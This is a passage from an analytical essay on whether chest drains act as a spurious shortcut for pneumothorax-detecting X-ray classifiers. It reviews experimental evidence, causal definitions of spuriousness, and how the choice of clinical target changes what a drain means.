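For the two larger sizes, the results are indistinguishable from chance. The reverse comparison gave 0.801 to 0.875. If CheXNet's only problem were poor detection of air in supine patients, performance should have dropped about equally in both comparisons, since the mix of sizes was again similar.

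Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 upright X-rays from the emergency department, which showed no tubes or other foreign material. Three board-certified radiologists supplied the reference labels. CheXNet scored 0.719 for pneumothorax. The combined readings of three radiology residents scored 0.964, and those of three residents from other specialties scored 0.837, so the pneumothoraces were visible to trained readers.

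CheXNet's score for pneumothorax fell from the 0.889 its developers had reported, but it did better on the emergency images than in the original publication for pleural effusion (0.897 against 0.864) and pneumonia (0.876 against 0.768). The drop was therefore particular to pneumothorax, rather than part of the general decline that classifiers often show at a new hospital. The absence of drains is a plausible reason, though a test with no drained images cannot confirm it.

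### Training sets skewed on purpose

The clearest sign that networks rely on drains comes from networks that researchers deliberately trained to do so. For *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen used training sets in which 75% of the positives and 25% of the negatives had drains. These sets were less skewed than the Munich data, where 75% of the patients with a one-sided pneumothorax and 13% of the negatives had a tube.

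Kina and Petersen then tested models on the two mixed comparisons. The first two rows below show networks that they trained in full. The other two show foundation models, which are large networks that other groups had trained on broad collections of images. Kina and Petersen added a small classifier to each of these without changing the network.

| Network | Training and test data | Drained positives, undrained negatives | Undrained positives, drained negatives |
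|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet | SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 |
| MedImageInsight | CheXpert | 0.899 | 0.640 |
| MedSigLIP | CheXpert | 0.878 | 0.577 |

The first network had an AUROC of 0.226, meaning that in more than three-quarters of the pairs it scored the negative with a drain above the pneumothorax without one. Faint air or random label errors would not produce this reversed ranking.

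The SIIM-ACR labels came from radiologists' masks, so they accurately recorded visible pneumothorax. The network's performance still fell to chance on undrained cases when the negatives had drains. A network can therefore rely on drains even when its labels are accurate, if drains predict those labels.

Each test set contained only 100 images, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain status, so small differences between rows are weak evidence. For CheXpert, the team also kept only the images on which a drain detector was most confident, which probably made the drains unusually easy for the networks to detect.

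### Newer and larger models

Not every classifier shows the gap. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, evaluated Annalise CXR, a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings, including drains. Annalise.ai, which sells the system, funded the study. Nine of the eleven authors were employed by the company or seconded to it. Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two.

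The test set had 2,557 studies from MIMIC-CXR and Australian clinics. Three thoracic radiologists labeled each study, with access to earlier and later images, reports and any CT reports. The AUROC for simple pneumothorax (without tension) was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without a drain. The team had decided in advance that a difference of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, and the confidence intervals ruled out a drop of that size.

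This is good evidence that a network can find a pneumothorax without help from a tube, although the undrained group included only 65 simple cases and 39 tension cases. It doesn't show that a tube has no effect on the score, because the team tested the undrained group after removing every patient with a drain, including the negatives. The overall figure includes drained negatives, but by the published counts there were only about 180 for simple pneumothorax. Comparisons between these and the undrained cases make up about 3% of all case-negative pairs. In principle, the system could have performed close to chance on those comparisons without bringing the overall AUROC below 0.981.

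Seah and colleagues attribute the good result to training on many findings. A network that has to report drains separately might well be less likely to confuse them with pneumothorax. As circumstantial evidence, they point out that performance fell most for patients who were not upright, the only tested subgroup missing from the 124 training labels, but they acknowledge that air is also harder to see in these patients. They did not train the same network on fewer findings for comparison, so the study can't separate the effect of extra labels from that of more accurate ones. The test images also came from the same population as the training images.

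Models trained on both images and text seem no more robust. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models of the CLIP type, which learn to match images with descriptions. To classify an X-ray, the team measured whether it was closer to the phrase "Chest Pneumothorax" or to "Chest No Findings". They reported the gap as a difference in adjusted AUPRC. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots PPV against sensitivity, and for a random classifier it is roughly equal to the prevalence. The adjusted version is

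1 − log(AUPRC) / log(prevalence),

which gives 0 for a random classifier and 1 for a perfect one. At a prevalence of 10%, for example, an AUPRC of 0.32 becomes 0.5.

Five of the six models did better when a drain was present, by 0.09 to 0.30. According to the abstract, all six did, but in the results section CXR-CLIP is an exception. That model's AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was only 0.45, so it probably showed no gap because it could not detect the condition at all.

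Sourget and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of potential reliance on drains. They tested on ChestX-ray14, where the positive labels seem to be less accurate for undrained images. Such errors would lower any model's scores on undrained images, whether or not it relied on drains, so they could be a common cause of the gap found in five models.

The smallest gap so far comes from an August 2026 paper by Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They froze the image network of MedCLIP, one of the six models, and trained simple classifiers called linear probes on its internal outputs. On the ChestX-ray14 test set, the final probe scored 0.840 with drains, 0.812 without and 0.839 overall. The drain labels for the negatives came from a network, which missed a drain in three of the five images the team examined.

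The team may also have compared each group of positives with negatives of the same drain status, which would fit the figures better than using the same negatives for both groups. The test set had 1,692 drained and 973 undrained positives, so shared negatives would give an overall AUROC of about 0.83, not 0.839. If the negatives were matched by drain status, the small gap between the groups would be weak evidence of how strongly the probe responds to tubes.

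The score of 0.812 also casts doubt on the assumption that 40% of the undrained labels are wrong. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, even a perfect detector could not score above 0.80, and a linear probe on a frozen network is unlikely to be perfect. Either fewer than 40% of the undrained labels in this test set are wrong, or the wrongly labeled images look more like a pneumothorax than ordinary negatives do.

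Pedersen and colleagues also trained probes at 16 earlier points in the network to see where its confidence developed. Confidence for images with and without a pneumothorax began to diverge only at the thirteenth. Small local marks had also taken effect late in previous experiments with artificial shortcuts, so the team considers the pattern consistent with reliance on drains. But the edge of a collapsed lung is also a small local feature, and a network that properly used it could show the same pattern.

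### Editing the image

Only the tests that included X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, in Munich and on the skewed datasets, clearly show that classifiers rely on drains. The performance gaps that Oakden-Rayner, Jiménez-Sánchez, Sourget and their colleagues measured are consistent with this, but wrong labels or harder cases could account for much of them. Even the stronger tests compare different patients. People with drains may also have air under the skin, recent surgical wounds or other devices, and a classifier could respond to any of these. Changing only one feature of an X-ray avoids much of this problem.

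In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed the pneumothorax from X-rays and kept the drain. Their editor is a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image in small steps, guided by a text prompt. They used one mask to mark the air as the region to edit and prompted the model with a standard phrase for a normal X-ray, "No acute cardiopulmonary process". A second mask covered the drain, and the program restored the original content there after every step. An older editing method without this second mask removed the drain along with the air. The diffusion model was trained on chest X-rays in which the two usually occur together, so it had learned the same association that the editor was supposed to test.

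The method also helps with a shortage of data. Only 1% of images in the CANDID-PTX dataset show a drain without a pneumothorax. The test set of real images had 16 of these, and the team produced 628 more by editing. They tested two classifiers on these images. One was an ordinary classifier trained on CANDID-PTX. The other was trained on SIIM-ACR images to outline the air and the drain as well as to detect pneumothorax.

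| Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained with outlines | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The ordinary classifier flagged a pneumothorax in about 82% of the edited images, although none of them should show one. The second classifier flagged only about 18%, which suggests that the edits left no obvious air behind, since it should otherwise have flagged most of the images too. Its errors could reflect a weaker reliance on drains or imperfect edits.

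The experiment shows that the ordinary classifier can give a positive result without the air. It does not prove that the drain was responsible, because every other trace of the illness and its treatment was still in the image. Testing that would require removing the drain from the image while keeping the air, or adding a drain to an image of a healthy chest. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of this kind, which adds or removes a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker in images used to detect heart disease, and measures how the prediction changes.

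If adding a chest tube did raise the score, this could be because the network has learned to associate tubes with the label or because it misclassifies the tube's edge as the edge of a lung. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists chest tubes among the common causes of false alarms, along with other line-like features such as skin folds and rib edges. Adding a different tube of similar width, such as a feeding tube, would help to separate these explanations. If the score rose just as much, misclassification of the tube's edge would be the more likely cause.

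All such tests depend on the quality of the edits. Pérez-García and colleagues discarded poor ones automatically, using another network that compares images with text, but they warn that this network may also be biased. For *RoentMod* (2025), another X-ray editor, board-certified radiologists validated the results instead. Radiologists can judge whether an edited X-ray looks realistic and shows the intended finding, but they may not notice faint traces of editing that a classifier can detect.

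Masking is a simpler option that needs no image generator. The tester covers the drain with a uniform patch and checks whether the score falls. However, a long, thin patch still shows where the tube was, and a network may treat it as a tube or react to its unnatural edge. Placing patches of the same shape on images without drains would show how much of the change comes from the patch itself.

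## What would make the drain a spurious cue

An editing experiment can show that a classifier responds to the tube, but not that it is wrong to do so. Calling the tube a spurious cue requires a further reason, and people who accept the same test results can disagree about what that reason is.

Papers on spurious correlations are often vague about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word usually means that two variables go together by chance, or because something else affects both, and neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers for their objections to the correlations they called spurious, and found that only 12 relied on causation.

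| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Relying on it does harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

Many papers contain more than one objection, so the shares overlap. The objection that a person would not use the cue is weak here, since a radiologist who sees a drain has good reason to look harder for leftover air. The other four objections are that the drain does not cause the disease, that its link to the label changes between settings, that it adds nothing to what people already know about the disease, and that relying on it harms the intended use. Some of these apply equally to the pleural line, which nobody wants a classifier to ignore.

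### From disease to label

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the drain, the main arrows are these:

- Disease → air in the pleural space → pleural line on the image
- Disease → diagnosis → clinician's decision → drain in the chest → tube on the image
- Infected fluid, a heart operation and so on → clinician's decision → drain in the chest
- Drain in the chest → less air
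- Image, patient history and earlier reports → new report → label

Pneumothorax therefore affects the image in two ways, through the air itself and through the drain a clinician inserts to treat it. Because the drain removes the air, a classifier that raises its score for a drain is partly responding to the patient's condition on an earlier day.

The causes of the label depend on how the dataset was made. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) proposes checking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing an X-ray could change the outline a radiologist draws on it, so the image is a cause of that label. It would not change a laboratory result, which is produced without the image.

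Labels from radiology reports are harder to place. The image is one cause of the report, but Castro and colleagues point out that the radiologist may also have used blood tests or other results. For a patient with a drain, the radiologist usually has the earlier reports too. The label then has two causes, what the image shows and what hospital staff already believed about the patient.

### Whether the drain causes the disease

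Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain "non-causal" because it is a treatment for pneumothorax. This label is nearly always correct, although a drain occasionally causes a pneumothorax when a doctor inserts it to remove fluid and lets air in. But the pleural line does not cause pneumothorax either, since both it and the drain are effects of the disease.

Most diagnosis also infers a cause from its effects. Castro and colleagues call a prediction task causal if it predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal if it does the reverse. Recognizing melanoma from a photograph is anticausal because the cancer produces the mole's appearance. Detecting pneumothorax from an X-ray is anticausal too. A rule against cues that do not cause the disease would exclude both the drain and the pleural line, leaving the classifier with little except risk factors.

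One might instead use the statistical definition. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, describes them as coincidental or as the product of some external variable. Bell and Wang discuss a good example, a pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues examined in 2018. It had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray. The token had no connection with the patients' lungs, but its position varied slightly between hospitals, as did the rate of pneumonia, so the hospital was the external variable that explained both.

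The drain does not fit this pattern well. The link exists mainly because doctors insert drains when they find a pneumothorax, so it is neither a coincidence nor mainly the product of a third factor. A small part of it does come from a shared cause, since lung surgery can leave both air and a drain in the chest.

A more promising version asks what would happen to the label if the cue changed. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two measures for this:

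- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

One definition sets the spuriousness of a feature at one minus its probability of sufficiency, which makes almost every feature somewhat spurious. It is more useful to separate low-sufficiency features that are irrelevant to the label from those that affect it in combination with their context. In a film review, the director's name is irrelevant because changing it doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" doesn't show on its own whether the review is positive, but removing it often reverses the meaning. A good model should ignore the name and use the word "not" together with its context.

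Suppose a radiologist labels each X-ray by whether it shows air in the pleural space. Erasing the drain from an image, or adding one to a normal image, would almost never change the label, so the drain is irrelevant to it. Erasing the pleural line would often change the label, so this causal test distinguishes the drain from the line.

The editing test separates the pleural line from the drain only because the image causes this label. If the label instead records whether the patient has a pneumothorax, as established by a CT scan for example, editing the X-ray does not change the label, whichever feature the editor removes. The line and the drain then both score zero.

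When labels are derived from reports, as in the datasets that made the drain notorious as a spurious cue, the drain can be a real cause of the label. The invented patient's day 4 image got a positive label only because the report explained what the tube was for. If an editor had removed the tube from the image before the radiologist read it, the radiologist might have written only that the lungs were clear, and the label would have been negative.

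*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) considers what to do when the label causes the features. One can then reverse the question and ask whether changing the label would change the feature. This test doesn't support calling the drain spurious either, because giving a healthy person a pneumothorax would produce a pleural line on the X-ray and, after diagnosis, possibly a drain as well.

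The drain differs from the pleural line in how it comes to appear on the X-ray. Whether air in the pleural space shows up as a pleural line depends only on the physics of X-rays and the patient's position, but a drain appears only after someone has noticed the pneumothorax, judged how serious it is and chosen a drain over observation or aspiration. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues come closer to this distinction with their other description of the drain, as a "healthcare process variable". The human decision is not a fault in itself, but it matters because people in different places or years decide differently.

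### How the link changes between hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients once. In both, 100 patients have a pneumothorax, and 5% of the other 900 have a drain for some other reason. Doctors at hospital A drain 80% of pneumothoraces, while those at hospital B prefer to wait or aspirate and drain only 20%.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | 20 |
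| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 80 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 45 | 45 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 855 | 855 |
| Risk of pneumothorax with a drain | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Risk of pneumothorax without a drain | 0.023 | 0.086 |

The risk with a drain at hospital A is 80/(80 + 45), and the other risks are calculated the same way. The disease is equally common at both hospitals and looks the same. Yet a program that learned the risks at hospital A would report twice the true risk for drained patients at hospital B and about a quarter of the true risk for the rest. It would predict 21 pneumothoraces among the 935 undrained patients at hospital B, where there are 80.

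A real classifier also uses signs of air. In this example, it detects a possible pleural line in 70% of patients with a pneumothorax and 7% of those without, whether or not they have a drain. (This is a simplification, since drains remove air.) For an undrained patient with a possible line, the risk is 14/(14 + 59.85), or 0.19, at hospital A and 56/(56 + 59.85), or 0.48, at hospital B. If hospital B used a classifier trained at hospital A with an alert threshold of 0.3, it would raise no alert for these patients, although nearly half of them would have a pneumothorax.

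Differences in practice are plausible, given how UK clinicians divided in the survey described earlier. A hospital could also change from A to B without any change in its patients, as guidance moves away from routine drainage. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns more generally that a model's inputs may reflect institutional practice or treatment decisions rather than disease, and that performance can suffer when the clinical pathway changes.

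An AUROC may barely reflect this, because a drain is still evidence of pneumothorax at hospital B, though weaker, and a classifier can rank patients fairly well even when its risk estimates are badly off. For the link to reverse, the drain rate among patients without a pneumothorax has to change too. On a ward of patients recovering from heart surgery, perhaps 30% of those without a pneumothorax have a drain. If doctors there drain 20% of pneumothoraces, the risk of pneumothorax is 0.07 with a drain and 0.11 without one, so a drain is weak evidence against the disease.

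Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, work through a similar case. A program diagnoses lung cancer from whether the patient has chest pain and whether they take aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it, and neither effect depends on the hospital. But smokers get more lung cancer and more heart disease, and doctors often prescribe them aspirin for the heart disease. If nobody has recorded who smokes, aspirin use becomes a sign of cancer, and how good a sign it is depends on local prescribing.

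Their causal graph has an extra square node that points to whatever may vary between hospitals, in this case the prescribing policy. They call an estimator stable if its predictions are statistically independent of the square nodes. In the graph for pneumothorax, the square would point to the clinician's decision to insert a drain, so a classifier that treats a drain as evidence of the disease would not be stable. The physics that links air to a pleural line would have no square, because it does not vary between hospitals.

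Aspirin and lung cancer share a cause, while the drain is an effect of the disease. That difference does not affect stability, because both predictions depend on a local policy. Instability is a better objection to the drain than "non-causal", because every symptom is non-causal but not every symptom is unstable.

Eisenstein offers a reason to expect the two complaints to overlap, though. In restaurant reviews, "pizza" and "amazing" may both go with high ratings. Reviewers in another town might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a town where "amazing" is an insult. He argues that frequencies tend to vary from one setting to another, while basic facts about meaning stay the same. How often doctors choose a drain is a frequency, whereas the fact that air looks black on an X-ray is much closer to a fact about meaning.

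The complaint needs qualifying, because the risk attached to any sign is a positive predictive value (PPV) and so changes with prevalence. If pneumothorax became ten times rarer at hospital A and doctors kept their habits, the risk with a drain would fall from 0.64 to 0.14. The risk with a pleural line that appeared in 80% of cases and 5% of other images would fall by the same amount. For the drain to be unstable in a way that the line is not, the share of pneumothorax cases that lead to a drain has to vary.

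Castro and colleagues distinguish prevalence shift, in which the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same, from manifestation shift, in which the disease shows itself differently in the body. Developers who know the new prevalence can correct for prevalence shift by reweighting the training examples. Castro and colleagues say that manifestation shift cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about how the settings differ. A new drain policy is a manifestation shift if one counts the tube as part of how a pneumothorax shows itself.

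Even the pleural line's link to the disease is not perfectly stable. The link is weaker in a ward that X-rays more patients lying flat. Early drainage also weakens it, because many patients will then have a diagnosed pneumothorax but no visible air.

*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) shows how awkward this can be, using the example of a program that detects meningitis, which can make blood pressure drop dangerously. Beta blockers also lower blood pressure, and doctors differ in how readily they prescribe them to smokers, who have a higher risk of meningitis in this example. Leaving beta blockers out of the program's inputs is not enough, because they still affect the blood pressure readings. Leaving out blood pressure as well would remove the program's only direct sign of the disease.

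If the label means "this patient has been diagnosed with a pneumothorax", hiding the tube from a classifier would not remove all influence of drain policy, because the amount of visible air would still depend on who had been treated. This problem mostly goes away if the label means "this image shows air".

Instability also depends on where people will use the system. Bell and Wang observe that researchers who object to cues that fail on new data rarely specify which data they mean. No cue holds up in every conceivable setting, so without some limit on the settings considered, every correlation would be spurious. A hospital that builds a classifier for its own use and keeps its drain policy has little reason to worry about the comparison between A and B. By this criterion, the drain could be spurious in a product sold to fifty hospitals but acceptable in a program used only at the hospital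 where it was trained.

A correlation can be stable without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so statisticians would call the link spurious. Moonlight could still predict the tides reasonably well, because the moon's phases follow a regular cycle. Doctors' use of chest drains follows a less regular pattern.

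### Whether the drain adds anything

A third complaint, that the drain gives no information beyond what people already know about the disease, is statistically wrong. At hospital A, the risk is 0.19 for an undrained patient with a possible pleural line, and 56/(56 + 3.15), or 0.95, for a patient with the same possible line and a drain. The drain helps distinguish a lung edge from a skin fold when the line is ambiguous, and a radiologist who knew the patient's history would reason in the same way.

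The drain would be redundant only if the target were whether this image shows air and the classifier could detect air perfectly, because the drain could not then change the answer. Real images are often unclear, so the drain provides some information even for this target.

Calling the drain a spurious cue makes more sense as a claim about whether the result is useful to the people who will read it. When a classifier labels an X-ray "pneumothorax" because of the drain, it gives the hospital a diagnosis the hospital had already made. In the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, most correct detections were in patients who had already been treated.

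But a classifier that found the pleural line in those patients would give the ward just as little information, so the complaint is about the target rather than the cue.

A pleural line can provide the first warning of a pneumothorax because it can appear before anyone suspects one, whereas a drain is placed for a pneumothorax only after the diagnosis. The presence of a drain is therefore close to useless as evidence for a positive result in a system meant to find cases that people have missed, however well it predicts the label.

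The drain may be useful to other users. A researcher searching an archive for every patient who had a pneumothorax does not care whether the hospital knew at the time. The drain would help to find patients whose lungs had re-expanded before the X-ray, and the researcher could discard those who had drains for fluid.

### Harm to the intended use

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mainly emphasize the danger to untreated patients, the group on which the classifier did worst. They add that a developer or regulator could approve such a system based on its overall score.

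This harm can occur without instability, even when every predicted risk is correct. At hospital A, a patient with a drain and no sign of a pleural line has a risk of 24/(24 + 41.85), or 0.36, of being labeled positive. The undrained patient with a possible line has a risk of 0.19. A classifier trained and used at hospital A could predict both risks exactly and would rank the drained patient higher. If radiologists read the images in that order, the untreated patient would wait longer.

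The drain is a sound predictor of this label because it adds information and is stable as long as hospital A keeps its policy. The ranking goes wrong because the label covers both treated and untreated patients, while the radiologists need to see the untreated ones first. Most of the harm comes from the absence of a drain, which lowers the score of each untreated patient. Someone who looked only at how the classifier responds when a drain is present would miss this.

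The complaint about harm therefore depends more directly than the others on how the program is used. The same ranking would do no damage in an archive search. Harm also does not automatically justify barring a program from using the drain. If the aim were to find untreated pneumothorax, the program would have to take account of whether the patient had a drain, and should lower the score if so. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the drain would then resemble the word "not", which does not determine the answer alone but is needed to get it right. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* makes the related argument that, in medical prediction generally, forcing a model to be independent of a variable is undesirable when the variable has a causal link to the outcome.

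Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without domain knowledge. For the drain, this means knowing how doctors at the relevant hospitals treat a pneumothorax, what the label records and who will act on the result, none of which can be learned from the pixels alone.

### Ink on a mole

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before a biopsy or an operation. The ink shows in the photograph, and a classifier trained on such photographs can learn to associate ink with melanoma. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *JAMA Dermatology*. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues summarize the study as showing that adding skin markings to an image can flip a neural network's output, and they list both pen marks and chest drains as examples of shortcuts.

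Ink on a mole, like the drain, is an effect of the disease that depends on a human decision. A melanoma changes how the mole looks, which worries the dermatologist, who then marks it with a pen. The link between ink and melanoma is also unstable. One clinic may mark only the moles it intends to remove, while another marks every mole it photographs, so a classifier trained at the first would raise false alarms at the second.

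However, dermatologists ink a mole because they suspect cancer, before anyone knows whether it is there, whereas doctors insert a drain as treatment. Castro and colleagues include this suspicion in their causal graph for skin lesions, since doctors send a patient for biopsy only if the mole looks suspicious. Biopsy results are therefore available only for suspicious moles. If a developer adds harmless moles that nobody thought worth marking to the dataset, the ink will separate the two classes better than the accuracy of the dermatologists' judgment would justify.

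Ink is riskier than a chest drain in use because the dermatologist may consult the classifier while the diagnosis is still open. If the ink causes a high score, the dermatologist may take it for a second opinion when it only repeats the first. Such a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary operation. When a chest drain causes a high score, the ward has usually made the diagnosis already, so a redundant alert is more likely. In both cases, though, patients without the mark may be harmed most, because the classifier gives lower scores to unmarked melanomas and undrained pneumothoraces.

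A drain also differs from ink in that it affects the patient's condition. Ink does nothing to the mole, so a dermatologist can wipe it off and retake the photograph without losing anything relevant to the diagnosis or the next step. A drain changes the amount of air around the lung, the danger to the patient and what the doctors should do next. Erasing it from the X-ray removes the cue that misled the classifier, but also the only sign on the image that someone has already treated the lung.

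## Four targets, and what the drain means for each

Whether a classifier should raise its score for a drain depends on what its developers want the score to predict. "Pneumothorax" can refer to at least four targets. A drain is strong evidence that the report records a pneumothorax or that the image shows one. It is weaker evidence of a pneumothorax that needs action, and by definition it rules out an untreated one.

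### Definitions

Four yes-or-no facts are enough to define the targets:

- *A*: the image shows air in the pleural space.
- *R*: the radiologist's report, as the labeling software processes it, records a pneumothorax.
- *D*: the patient has a chest drain in place.
- *N*: the patient has a pneumothorax that calls for a new clinical step now.

| Target | Definition | Needed to check a label |
|---|---|---|
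| Visible pneumothorax | *A* | the image |
| Reported pneumothorax | *R* | the report |
| Untreated pneumothorax | *A* and not *D* | the image, and whether the patient has a drain |
| Actionable pneumothorax | *N* | the patient's condition and the treatments on offer |

*N* is the hardest target to determine because it compares two courses of treatment. A doctor has to judge how the patient would probably fare under the present plan and under the best available change to it, such as a first drain, a replacement for a blocked drain, or an operation. *N* holds if the change would help enough to justify its risks.

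"Untreated" means only that the patient has no drain. A pneumothorax that doctors have diagnosed and decided to observe is therefore untreated, but it has not been overlooked.

### A thousand invented images

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, and 100 of them show a drain. Suppose also that radiologists report every pneumothorax they can see, and that air too faint to see never needs action.

| Images | Number | Visible | Reported | Untreated | Actionable |
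|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, stable air | 40 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Drain, worsening air | 10 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Drain, lung re-expanded, pneumothorax still in the report | 30 | no | yes | no | no |
| Drain for another reason, no air | 20 | no | no | no | no |
| No drain, air that needs action | 20 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No drain, air that can wait | 10 | yes | yes | yes | no |
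| No drain, no air | 870 | no | no | no | no |

The risk of each target with and without a drain follows from these counts. The last column gives the AUROC of a program that detects only drains.

| Target | Risk with a drain | Risk without a drain | AUROC of the drain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 50/100 = 0.50 | 30/900 = 0.033 | 0.79 |
| Reported | 80/100 = 0.80 | 30/900 = 0.033 | 0.85 |
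| Untreated | 0/100 = 0 | 30/900 = 0.033 | 0.45 |
| Actionable | 10/100 = 0.10 | 20/900 = 0.022 | 0.62 |

So the same program would look like a fairly good classifier of reported pneumothorax and do worse than chance on untreated pneumothorax.

The drain's value also depends on what else the classifier can see. Splitting the images by whether they show air gives these risks:

| Target | Air, drain | Air, no drain | No air, drain | No air, no drain |
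|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Untreated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actionable | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

When the target is visible pneumothorax, a classifier that detects air perfectly gains nothing from the drain. When the target is reported pneumothorax, the drain still helps, but only on images without air, where the report may record a pneumothorax that the image does not show. A network trained on report-derived labels can therefore fit them better by relying on the drain, even if it already detects air perfectly.

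Over all 1,000 images, a drain raises the risk of actionable pneumothorax from 0.022 to 0.10, because patients with drains are much more likely to have air in the chest. Among the images that show air, a drain lowers the risk from 0.67 to 0.20, because someone is usually already treating the problem. A good classifier for this target would therefore raise its score for a drain when the presence of air was unclear, and lower it when air was clearly visible. Training the classifier to ignore the drain would prevent both adjustments.

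These results depend on the invented counts. If only two of the 100 drained patients were getting worse, the risk of actionable pneumothorax with a drain would be 0.02, slightly lower than without one. So in a hospital where drains rarely fail, a drain could be weak evidence against actionable pneumothorax.

### When a drained patient needs help

Untreated and actionable pneumothorax each have 30 positives in the example, but only 20 cases are positive for both. The other ten actionable cases are patients whose drains are not removing enough air. A clot or kink can block the tube, the tube can slip until its holes no longer lie in the pleural space, or a large leak can let air in faster than the tube lets it out. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, lists a blocked chest drain among the reasons to suspect a pneumothorax.

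Patients whose drains fail may be in more danger than many who have no drain. If the tube is blocked and the leak continues, pressure builds up while clinicians assume the drain is relieving it. Slow recovery is also common, as in the trial that Raza and colleagues analyzed, though it does not always require a change in treatment. A classifier trained to find untreated pneumothorax would label every drained patient negative, including those whose drains have failed.

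Conversely, ten of the undrained patients need no action. Doctors may have good reason to leave the air alone, as they did for most patients assigned to conservative care in the trial by Brown and colleagues.

Developers also have to specify which steps count as action. In the example, only steps that deal with the air count. Removing a drain is also a new clinical step, and if it counted, the 30 patients with re-expanded lungs might all become positive, which would raise the risk with a drain from 0.10 to 0.40. The labels would still vary between doctors, since Veale and colleagues describe the timing of removal as controversial and note large differences in practice.

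### Predicting an outcome that treatment can change

Statisticians who build prediction models face a similar difficulty when patients start treatment after the prediction. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, argue that a "patient's risk" is ambiguous until the model's developers state how they account for treatment. They describe four quantities that a model could target, which they call predictimands.

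Let *T* be the time until a bad event, *V* the time until treatment starts and *h* the end of the period of interest. Let *T*∞ be the time until the event if the patient were never treated. All probabilities below are conditional on what doctors know about the patient at the start.

| Strategy | Probability | Dialysis patient aged 50, ten years | Invented pneumothorax patients, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
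| Ignore treatment | P(*T* ≤ *h*) | 43% | 12% |
| Count treatment as an outcome | P(*T* ≤ *h* or *V* ≤ *h*) | 95% | 88% |
| Predict until treatment | P(*T* ≤ *h* and *T* < *V*) | 34% | 8% |
| Predict as if untreated | P(*T*∞ ≤ *h*) | 59–62% | 40% |

The dialysis figures come from a Dutch study of 2,045 patients with kidney failure, in which the event is death and the treatment is a kidney transplant. The same patient has a 43% chance of dying within ten years under the usual transplant policy, but a 34% chance of dying before getting a transplant. The 95% is the chance of either dying or getting a transplant, which leaves a 5% chance of being alive and still on dialysis.

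The pneumothorax column describes 100 similar patients with a large pneumothorax and no drain yet. Without treatment, 40 would deteriorate within a day. Doctors immediately drain 80, chosen without regard to risk, and four of those 80 still deteriorate. Of the 20 left without a drain, eight deteriorate. Ignoring treatment gives an outcome rate of 12% (4 + 8 patients), and counting treatment as an outcome gives 88% (80 + 8 patients).

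A doctor deciding whether to insert a drain needs the 40% figure, which is the risk without one. The 12% figure is accurate, but only because doctors drain most of these patients. If they stopped because the risk looked low, it would rise to 40%. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox, and conclude that only the as-if-untreated risk can inform a decision to start treatment. *QRISK3*, a widely used program that predicts heart attacks and strokes, has the same limitation. Its developers ignored statins that patients began taking during the study, so its figures may understate the risk for someone who will never take them. *From algorithms to action* applies the criticism to outcome models in general, because their predictions depend on doctors continuing to make the same treatment decisions as in the past.

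Estimating the as-if-untreated risk is difficult. The 40% was easy to recover from the invented data because the 20 undrained patients were typical of all 100. Real doctors drain the sickest patients first, so those left without a drain tend to be healthier. Van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions that developers need:

- Exchangeability: the data include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
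- Positivity: some patients of every relevant type went untreated for long enough to observe.
- Consistency: patients' untreated outcomes would be the same in a world where the treatment did not exist.

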